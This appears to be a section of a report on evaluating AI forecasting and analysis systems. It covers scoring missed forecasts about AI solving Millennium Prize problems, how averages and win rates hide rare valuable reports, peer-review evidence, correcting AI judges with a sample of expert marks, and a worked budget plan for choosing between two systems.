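Leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Six of these seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, were still open when they made the forecast. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved one by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, an article for Estonia's public broadcaster, adds that about 10,000 AI agents did the work in 88 hours. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI solved a second problem by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

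If an event happens, a 5% forecast of it has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.00. Forecasting 25% instead would improve a forecaster's mean Brier score over 500 questions by less than 0.001, so even the most surprising event of the year would hardly affect a leaderboard.

One such miss is weak evidence against the forecasters. Events they put at 5% might happen 5% of the time, or on questions about AI they might happen 25% of the time. The proof was five times as likely under the second possibility, so someone who had thought that possibility 20% likely should now think it about 56% likely.

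Even that is too much if people are discussing this forecast only because it failed. If the forecasters had made twenty independent 5% forecasts about AI, the chance of at least one coming true would have been 64% with perfect calibration and over 99% if the real rate were 25%. Learning that at least one came true therefore favours the 25% rate by a factor of only about 1.6. An evaluator needs to see all the forecasts, including those that drew no attention.

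The wording of the question also matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, but 40% by 2030. A solution counted only if the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised it, and the Institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof published in September 2026 can't qualify by the end of 2027, so the 2% forecast will probably score very well even though AI has already solved two of the problems. A reader who took the forecast as a judgement of what AI could do would have badly misunderstood it.

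Several misses in the same year may add little evidence beyond the first, because they can share a cause. If five events are independent and each has a 5% chance, the chance of all five happening is about three in ten million. If all five depend on whether AI improves faster than expected, that chance could be as high as 5%. The same applies to the two proofs. If solutions arrived independently, at a rate that gave a 5% chance of at least one in a year, the chance of two in a year would be about 1 in 800. But an AI system that can solve one problem is more likely to solve another, so the second proof is much weaker evidence than it would be if solutions were independent.

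A long run of yearly misses in the same direction suggests a faulty method, because forecasters see each year's results before they forecast the next. If their forecasts are calibrated, progress has a 50% chance of beating their median each year, whatever happened before, so it should do so five years in a row only 3% of the time. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts regard the underestimates of AI progress from 2022 to 2026 as one big correlated failure. A shared cause can explain why many forecasts failed together in 2022, but forecasters should have allowed for it by 2026. One possible fault, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that starting from historical base rates, usually the best approach, may work badly for AI.

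One reason for caution is that people single out AI because of its run of surprises, and about one in thirty forecasting fields would have such a run by luck. Another is that the misses have not all been large. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with results on AI benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median was too low on a test of simple computer tasks (60% against a result of 72.6%) and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (by 20 percentage points). People may be better at extending a benchmark's trend by a year than at judging when AI will do something for the first time.

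Telling an AI forecaster to expect rapid AI progress might correct forecasts that were too low on average, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which unlikely events are about to happen. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a system given this instruction raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what rapid progress would imply for each one.

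## Valuing rare but important insights

A rare insight is something useful that seldom appears in a system's output, such as the one report in a hundred that changes what its reader decides. It needn't be about anything unusual. For example, a food importer might receive 99 reports that summarise the latest news of a dock strike, and one pointing out that its shipping contract lets it switch ports free of charge until Thursday. Forecasters try to give the right probability to rare events in the world, and evaluators can count those events as they happen, but they will count a rare insight only if a reader notices it.

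### Two systems and a sample of twenty

Suppose two systems each write 100 reports, and the client can put a value on every one. The steady system's reports are worth 1 each, for a total of 100. The erratic system writes 99 reports worth 0.5 each and one worth 100, for a total of 149.5, so the client gets about 50% more value from it.

A reviewer who reads 20 of the erratic system's reports will probably reach the opposite conclusion. If one report in a hundred is valuable, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including none. The reviewer then sees only reports worth 0.5 and judges the system half as good as the steady one. If the sample includes one valuable report, the average is about 5.5, and the erratic system looks more than five times as good. The true ratio is about 1.5, and no sample of 20 can give a figure close to it.

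The reviewer would have to read about 300 reports to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one valuable one. At GDPval's average of $86 per review, that would cost about $26,000. Showing that the erratic system has the higher average would take about 1,500 reports, by the formula used earlier to compare two forecasters. The number is so large because the values have a standard deviation of 9.9, while the averages differ by only 0.495.

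### What each measure rewards

| Measure | Steady system | Erratic system | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 1 | 1.495 | Value per report, however unevenly spread |
| Median value | 1 | 0.5 | A good typical report |
| Head-to-head comparisons won | 99% | 1% | Being better more often, by any margin |
| Best of 100 | 1 | 100 | One outstanding report, whatever the rest are like |
| Total value | 100 | 149.5 | Value and volume together |

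Win rates are common in tests of AI systems, but here they are the most misleading measure. An Elo rating based on these comparisons would put the steady system about 800 points ahead. Total value is also flawed, because it rewards volume. A system that wrote 1,000 reports worth 0.2 each would have a higher total than either of these two, but someone would have to read all the reports.

Even reviewers who read every report can miss the difference if their marking scale has a ceiling. On ODNI's scale, the steady system's reports might all rate "good" (2 out of 3), while the erratic system gets 99 marks of "fair" (1) and one "excellent" (3). The steady system then averages 2 and the erratic one 1.02. The excellent report is worth 200 times as much as a fair one, but its mark is only three times as high.

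Best-of-many suits a client who can run a system repeatedly and use only the best result, but only if someone can recognise that result. A client who picks one of the erratic system's reports at random gets the valuable one only 1% of the time. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so failed attempts waste little more than computing time, but no such checker exists for a report on Japan's consumer market.

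Even in mathematics, checking a proof establishes only that it is correct. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, signed a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), which describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The medallists complain that AI companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or write them up properly. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the value lies in understanding, but that what counts as understanding changes over time. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs, as they already do with very long human ones. Both sides therefore accept that counting solved problems leaves out part of what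 makes a solution valuable.

### Whether reviewers recognise exceptional work

For most analysis, people have to recognise the important insights. The closest evidence on how well they do this comes from peer review of research, where citations show which papers other researchers later used.

In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals. Manuscripts that reviewers scored higher generally received more citations. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, including 12 that they never sent to reviewers.

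This result doesn't show that editors are worse than chance at spotting exceptional papers, because the journals accepted only 62 of the 808 manuscripts. If they had chosen 62 at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result does suggest that editors aren't very good at it, since editors who accepted even one in five such papers would have missed all 14 only about 4% of the time. Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable, because editors turn away good papers that don't suit their readers.

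Grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did better. Among 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, after controlling for the applicant's field, record and institution. It was also associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, so the scores were, if anything, more informative about exceptional work than about ordinary work. However, these figures cover only funded grants, so they leave out any brilliant proposals that reviewers rejected. The scores were also weak predictors for individual grants. Among grants scored in the best 20 percentiles, they explained less than 1% of the variation in output.

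Rejected work is the better place to look for missed insights. Some funders use "golden tickets", which let one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of a panel would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the idea behind them on 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by different rules, selected a number equal to 10% of that year's accepted papers, and looked up their citations two years later.

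Papers with the highest average scores were 6.6 percentile points above a random draw. After adjusting for the average score, papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer were 1.1 points below a random draw, a difference that could easily be chance. A lone enthusiast's score therefore seems to be mostly noise, though a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully. Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers, and warns that a null result for the average "is not a null on the tail". Percentiles make the tail especially hard to see, because a paper with ten times the citations of one at the 99th percentile can rank at most one point higher.

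The results also depend on which outcome is measured. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined the same conference but measured how disruptive papers were. Review scores had almost no correlation with this measure (at most 0.005), and 10.3% of rejected papers were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of accepted ones. Citations are only a proxy for importance, because researchers cite useful methods more than surprising ideas, and acceptance by a famous journal brings a paper readers it might not otherwise have had.

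*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that didn't use citations. The researchers ran a grant competition at a US medical school and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 expert evaluators, which gave 2,130 scores. Applicants and evaluators were anonymous. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower.

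Boudreau and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that experts misjudge ideas outside the established approach. If so, a larger panel wouldn't help, because its members would share the error. But the team couldn't rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average. If they do, reviewers who score proposals by their average prospects would be right to mark them down, though a funder looking for one great success might still reasonably want them.

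People may know something about their own work that reviewers don't. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers who had submitted several papers to the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023 to rank their own. Of the 22 papers that later gained more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors and 5 were ranked last. The conference rejected 7 of the 22. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice but received a review score of only 5 out of 10. But reviewers' initial scores did nearly as well overall, placing 14 of the 22 at the top of an author's submissions and 6 at the bottom. With so few papers, the authors' advantage may be luck. It is also unclear whether an AI system could rank its own reports this way.

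### AI ideas before and after someone tried them

Reviewers usually judge AI-generated research ideas before anyone carries them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about prompting language models to carry out. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts produced the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

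| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On every measure, the AI ideas clearly scored higher than the human ideas as proposals, but their scores fell significantly more once the papers were finished. The human ideas then had a lead that could be due to chance. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the finished papers could see that it hadn't, or that the experiment lacked a proper comparison. In most cases, the proposals' scores correlated only weakly with the papers' scores. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to result in papers rated less exciting.

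This is good evidence that reviewers can't reliably pick out the best ideas in advance. It is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it can't show how often an AI produces an exceptional idea. If one AI idea in a hundred were exceptional, a sample of 24 would include none 79% of the time. Carrying out ideas is also an imperfect way to judge them because, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out, the result depends partly on the skill of whoever does the work.

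*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that 26 AI models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. When deciding whether to adopt an idea, the scientists gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. These preferences may be sensible for someone with one laboratory and a limited budget, but they mean that an unusual idea has to be much more convincing than a familiar one to be adopted.

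AI judges could in principle sift thousands of ideas for the best one, but those that Bao and colleagues tested were poor at it. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any quality, and most of the ratings fell slightly above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme ratings barely increased the spread. A judge that rates nearly everything the same is little use for picking the best of many ideas, even if its average rating is about right.

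A model the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, 69% of the time it picked the idea that a scientist had rated more novel. By comparison, conference reviewers judging pairs of papers agree with one another about 61% of the time. Nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true, so the model learned to predict scientists' ratings rather than which ideas turn out to matter.

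### Paying for the misses

A developer could excuse almost any weak record by saying that the system's great report hasn't come yet. Rewarding rare hits also encourages bold claims, because a system that makes enough of them will eventually be right about something. A fair test therefore needs a definition of a hit and a claimed hit rate, both fixed in advance. If a developer claims one hit per hundred reports, 300 independent reports without a hit would be strong evidence against the claim, because a system with that hit rate would have such a run only about 5% of the time.

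The misses also have costs, which the totals above leave out:

net value = benefit of the reports − time spent reading and checking − harm from bad advice

Suppose ten of the erratic system's 100 reports contain a supposed major finding, and only one of the ten is right. If each check reduces the value to the client by 5 units, the erratic system's total falls from 149.5 to 99.5, slightly below the steady system's. The erratic system also loses its lead if its ordinary reports do any harm on average, because its one valuable report is worth exactly as much as all 100 of the steady system's. Repeated false alarms may also make the client stop checking, in which case the valuable report is worth nothing.

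AI reviewers of scientific papers show this trade-off. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than even the best human reviewer of a paper, but more of their points were wrong. An author can probably dismiss a mistaken criticism within an hour, so finding more significant problems is worth the extra mistakes. But a hospital that changes a treatment because of a mistaken warning may harm patients before anyone finds the error.

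Harmful reports can be as rare as brilliant ones, and a random review misses them just as easily. If one report in a hundred contains advice that would ruin the client, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including none. An evaluator who gives a system credit for its best report should look equally hard for its worst. Some reports should be chosen for review because they contain bold claims or concern costly decisions.

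## Combining scores with expert review

An organisation that can pay for a hundred expert reviews a year has to decide which reports its experts will read and what it can leave to scores. If the experts read only the reports that look risky, they may catch some bad mistakes, but they won't learn how good the average report is. They can estimate that average from a random sample, but will probably miss the report that matters most.

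### Minimum standards and separate results

A buyer can save experts' time by setting minimum scores. For example, before an expert reads anything, it can reject any report that cites a nonexistent source and any forecasting system that does worse than the base rate. This works only for faults that no other merit could make up for. A minimum readability score might have removed the one report from which the food importer learned that it could switch ports free of charge.

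Minimum scores should also allow for luck. If chance moves a measured Brier score by about 0.01, a system whose true score is 0.01 better than the minimum will still fail about 16% of the time. Once developers know the minimum, they will aim at it, so by Goodhart's law a pass becomes weaker evidence.

For systems that pass, an evaluator can publish separate results for forecasting, evidence, reasoning and usefulness, because an average can hide a low score. For example, a system that scores 10 for evidence and 90 for each of the others still averages 70.

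The buyer still has to pick one system, though. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) point out that any unambiguous way of ranking systems is equivalent to choosing a single metric. Separate results therefore still have to be weighted, but the weighting is left to the buyer, who knows what the decision is. Buyers may favour a system they already liked, so they should write down their weighting rule before they see the results.

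### Correcting an AI judge with a sample of expert marks

An AI judge can mark every report, but its marks may be too high or too low. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use all of those marks and correct them with a small number of expert ones. Let m be the judge's average mark on N reports, and let d be the average amount by which the judge's marks exceed the experts' on n other reports. Then

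corrected average = m − d

standard error = √(s_d²/n + s_m²/N)

where s_m is the spread (standard deviation) of the judge's marks and s_d is the spread of the differences.

Suppose the judge marks 1,000 reports at an average of 7.0 out of 10. On a separate random sample of 100, the experts' marks average 1.2 lower than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 5.8. If the marks have a standard deviation of 2 and the differences a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is √(1/100 + 4/1000), or about 0.12. The 100 expert marks alone would give a standard error of 2/√100, or 0.20. Reaching 0.12 with experts alone would take about 286 reviews.

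Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". It doesn't require the judge to be good, because a bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. But it does depend on some conditions, which Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out:

- The reports that experts mark must be a random sample of the same kind of reports as the rest. If experts pick the ones that interest them, the correction fits only those.
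- The judge must be fixed independently of the experts' marks. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 100 expert marks, and then uses the same 100 to correct it, will get a margin of error that is too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping.
- The judge must have the information it needs for every report. It can't, for example, see the cited sources for some reports and not for others.

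The method also assumes the experts' marks are correct. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) acknowledges that it does nothing about unreliable experts. If the experts all favour long reports, the corrected average will have the same bias. The method doesn't make individual marks accurate either. Subtracting 1.2 from every report's mark gives the right average, but a typical report would still be about one mark out.

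### How many expert reviews this saves

If the differences in the example had a spread above about 1.9, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the experts' marks alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its marks are less informative, so its estimate is essentially never less precise than one that ignores the judge.

The savings are often smaller than the example suggests. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 1,000 reports. On another 100 that experts also review, it accepts 12 that they reject and rejects 2 that they accept, so the corrected acceptance rate is 10 points lower, at 70%. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this estimate a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 4.6 from the 100 expert reviews alone. The judge's 1,000 verdicts reduce the standard error about as much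 as 44 more expert reviews would.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for right-or-wrong scores, no correction of this kind can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it marks. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. An evaluator testing a new leading system should therefore not expect the nearly threefold saving in the first example.

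Dorner and colleagues also show that, without the correction, a judge can give the best system the lowest score. Suppose several systems are right whenever the judge is right, and sometimes when the judge is wrong. The judge will mark those extra right answers as mistakes, so the systems with more of them will score lower. Even a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time could overrate one system by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15, so an evaluator has to estimate the correction separately for each system.

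Kim applies the same mathematics to planning a study. If an evaluator wants the precision of 200 expert reviews, and a pilot study suggests that the judge's marks explain 70% of the variation in the experts' marks, then 65 expert reviews are enough when combined with 2,000 judge marks. However many judge marks are added, the evaluator still needs at least 60 expert reviews, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7). If the true share of variation explained is below 70%, the study will be less precise than planned.

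### Reviewing important reports more often

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports concern very costly decisions. A random sample of 100 would include only about five of them. The evaluator can instead review a random 40 of the 50 and a random 60 of the other 950.

A plain average of those 100 marks would be misleading. If experts give the costly reports an average of 4.0 and the others 5.9, the plain average is 5.1, although the average for all 1,000 reports is 5.8. The remedy is to weight each mark by one divided by the report's chance of selection. Each costly report had a chance of 40/50 and stands for 1.25 reports, while each of the others had a chance of 60/950 and stands for about 15.8:

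(40 × 1.25 × 4.0 + 60 × 15.8 × 5.9)/1,000 ≈ 5.8

The estimate is unbiased as long as every report has some chance of selection and the evaluator knows that chance. It is less precise, though, because fewer reviews cover the ordinary reports. With a spread of 2 in the marks, the standard error of the overall average rises from 0.20 to about 0.25. But the evaluator has 40 marks on the reports that matter most.

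Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this weighting with the correction for a judge. If π is a report's chance of selection, then

estimate = average over all reports of [judge's mark + (expert's mark − judge's mark)/π]

where the part after the plus sign counts only for reports that an expert reviewed. To make the estimate as precise as possible, they choose π in proportion to how wrong the judge is likely to be. In some of their tests, on data such as opinion polls and proteins, this saved over 80% of the labels that a method without machine learning would need. However, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that the gains depend on knowing where the model is uncertain, which is hard to measure. A report that the judge was wrongly sure about has a small π, so if an expert does review it, one mark can swing the whole estimate.

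Simpler groupings are safer but save fewer reviews. In Kim's example, there are two kinds of report, 500 of each, and the judge predicts experts' marks well on the first kind and poorly on the second. The best plan takes 33 reviews of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total, while reviewing both at the same rate would take about 101.

### Which mistakes are worth a reviewer's time

Reviewers may also want to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them, and for that the riskiest reports aren't always the best ones to read. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank each answer by

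(chance that it is wrong × ease of correction × harm if wrong) / cost of review

A test of the full formula used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone caught about as many wrong answers as ranking by the full formula. But a reviewer could have corrected only 43 of them from the available evidence, compared with 102 under the full formula.

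The formula did this partly by leaving out the errors that were hardest to correct. It sent nearly all the wrong numbers to review, but in one detailed breakdown it sent none of the answers that claimed more than their evidence supported. Ranking by risk alone left less severity-weighted harm. Park and colleagues also gave no credit for withholding a bad answer that nobody could correct, though withholding a bad report is often sensible. For analysis, where overstated claims are a central worry, "ease of correction" should probably mean how easily a reviewer can stop the harm.

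Another common approach is to send experts the reports on which two AI judges disagree. This finds borderline cases with little effort but misses every error that the judges share, so experts should always review some randomly chosen reports as well.

### When the more accurate system is less useful

Ish and colleagues modelled AI systems that choose which items an intelligence analyst should look at. If such a system flags a useless item, it wastes the analyst's time, which is easy to measure. The harm from missing a useful item is harder to measure, because it could range from nothing to a missed attack. The model therefore calculates how many useful items the analyst will find in the time available, rather than estimating that harm.

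In their example, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to look at 100. If the analyst chose at random, they would find one useful image every ten days on average.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% |
| Useful images flagged, of 10 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Useless images flagged, of 9,990 | about 200 | about 100 |
| Useful images found in 100 looks | 3 | 1 |

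System 2 is more accurate because nearly all the images are useless and it flags fewer of them. But about 3% of the images that System 1 flags are useful, compared with 1% for System 2, so an analyst who reviews the same number of flagged images from each system finds about three times as many useful ones with System 1.

The choice of system can also depend on how much time the analyst has. Suppose one system flags 20 images, five of them useful, and another flags 200, nine of them useful. An analyst who has time for 20 images will find five useful ones with the first system and about one with the second. An analyst who has time for 200 will find five with the first and nine with the second. A buyer who hires more analysts may therefore need to adjust or replace the system. Ish and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the use changes.

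This simple model treats every item as either useful or useless and assumes that the analyst picks at random among the flagged ones. For systems that write reports, Ish and colleagues found no comparable way to calculate the benefit and suggested holding the reports to the same standards as human analysts' work.

### Checking a judge on resolved questions

Before relying on an AI judge for questions that won't resolve for years, an evaluator can test it on questions that have already resolved. These must have resolved after the judge's training data ends, so that the data doesn't include the outcomes. The judge compares pairs of rationales, without being given the outcomes, and predicts which forecast was more accurate. If its choices are no better than chance, there is no reason to trust it on long-term questions.

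Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because resolved questions aren't a random sample. They tend to be short-term, precise and well covered by the news. This violates the first condition for prediction-powered inference, so a correction estimated on resolved questions may be wrong for unresolved ones. An evaluator can partly check this by seeing whether the judge does worse on questions that took longer to resolve. If it does much worse on questions that took six months than on those that took two weeks, there is little reason to trust it on questions that will take ten years.

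### Forecasting what a careful review would conclude

In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen (2018) suggested that people, and later AI systems, could predict the results of intensive evaluations of things such as research papers or the value of a project. An organisation would then carry out only some of those evaluations.

Suppose a foundation has 500 reports and can afford a thorough panel review of 25. AI systems forecast the panel's mark for every report, giving probabilities for a range of possible marks. The foundation then picks 25 reports at random, pays for the reviews and scores the forecasts with CRPS. Report quality has no natural outcome to score forecasts against, but the panel's marks provide one within weeks. The forecasters don't know which reports will be picked, so they have the same reason to be honest about every one. The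 foundation can use the other 475 forecasts in place of reviews, and can use the 25 reviews to correct those forecasts for any general bias.

The evaluation can also come much later. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* describes forecasters predicting what a trusted judge will say in ten years about how much a policy added to GDP from 2020 to 2030. The judge will have far better data than anyone has today, but still won't know what would have happened without the policy, and may rate a decision too highly because it turned out well, as the subjects in Baron and Hershey's experiments did. The organisers should keep the forecasts sealed, because reading them may influence the judge's verdict.

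A forecast of a review can be no better than the review. If the panel likes polished prose, forecasters will learn to predict high marks for it, and their high scores won't show whether the panel was right. Forecasting reviews therefore works best where careful review is much better than quick review. The Unjournal's comparisons of AI ratings with paid reviews can show how well AI predicts a careful review, but not how often the reviewers were right.

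### Hidden and rotating tests

All of these methods become less reliable if developers can practise on the test. Even if an evaluator hides the questions, the rubric and the experts' marks, every published score reveals some information about them. A developer who can submit many versions of a system also benefits from the winner's curse, because the highest of many scores is likely to be inflated by luck. Evaluators should therefore limit the number of entries to a hidden test and confirm the winner's score on unused questions.

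A rotating test uses new questions each time, which in forecasting can be written about upcoming events. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament scored 173 bots on 297 new questions, and FutureSearch says its automatic system can keep producing questions like the 1,499 it wrote for late 2025. New questions also test claims based on old ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* observed in the spring that most claims that bots had matched the best humans came from backtests whose results nobody had reliably reproduced in large live tests. The near-ties in Metaculus's 2026 tournaments are better evidence.

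One round of evaluation may be harder than the next, so a better score doesn't prove that a system has improved. Running an old system alongside the new ones on the same questions solves this for forecasts. The problem is harder to solve for expert review, because the experts change too. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on executives' decisions, notes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding new models becomes infeasible once the original experts are no longer available. An evaluator can reduce the problem by including a few old reports in each new batch without identifying them as old. If the new experts mark those reports half a point lower than the original experts did, they are probably stricter, and the evaluator can adjust for it.

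### A plan for choosing between two systems

Suppose the food importer has $20,000 and three months to choose between systems A and B, which both forecast port disruptions and write briefings on how to respond. The figures in this example are invented, except for the $86 per review, which is GDPval's average.

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| 250 live questions, answered by both systems at $8 a forecast | $4,000 |
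| Checking the 250 answers by hand, 13 minutes each at $50 an hour | $2,700 |
| Briefings on 200 topics from both systems, at $5 each | $2,000 |
| AI judge's marks on all 400 briefings | $100 |
| 120 expert reviews | $10,320 |
| Second opinions on up to 10 serious faults | $860 |
| **Total** | **$19,980** |

The importer keeps the questions and topics hidden from both suppliers until the test begins. Forty of the topics concern decisions worth more than $100,000. Experts review unlabeled briefings from both systems on a random 30 of those 40 topics and a random 30 of the other 160. The judge's prompt stays the same throughout.

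Before seeing any results, the importer writes down its rule for choosing a system. It will reject any system that forecasts worse than the base rate. If one system forecasts better than the other by more than twice the standard error, the importer will choose it unless its briefings on costly topics are clearly worse. If the difference is smaller, the importer will choose the system with the better briefings on costly topics.

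| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (base rate: 0.210) | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| Judge's average mark | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Corrected mark, all topics | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Corrected mark, costly topics | 5.4 | 6.6 |

A leads B on both automatic scores, so a buyer who looked only at those would choose A. But A's lead in forecasting is 0.010 with a standard error of about 0.008, so it could easily be luck. The judge also overrated A more than B. On A's briefings, the judge's marks were 2.0 above the experts' on costly topics and 1.0 above on the rest. Costly topics make up a fifth of the total, so the correction for A is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.2. On B's briefings, the judge's marks were 0.5 above the experts' on both kinds of topic, so the correction for B is 0.5.

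Over all topics, B's lead of 0.4 is barely twice its standard error of 0.19. On costly topics, its lead is 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.26, so the rule selects B. These standard errors hold if the gap between the experts' marks for the two briefings varies by about 1.5 marks from topic to topic, and the judge's error in estimating that gap varies by about 1.2.

The plan can't show that B is safe, because 60 reviews could easily miss a rare piece of ruinous advice. The importer should still have someone who knows the shipping business read each briefing before acting on an expensive recommendation.
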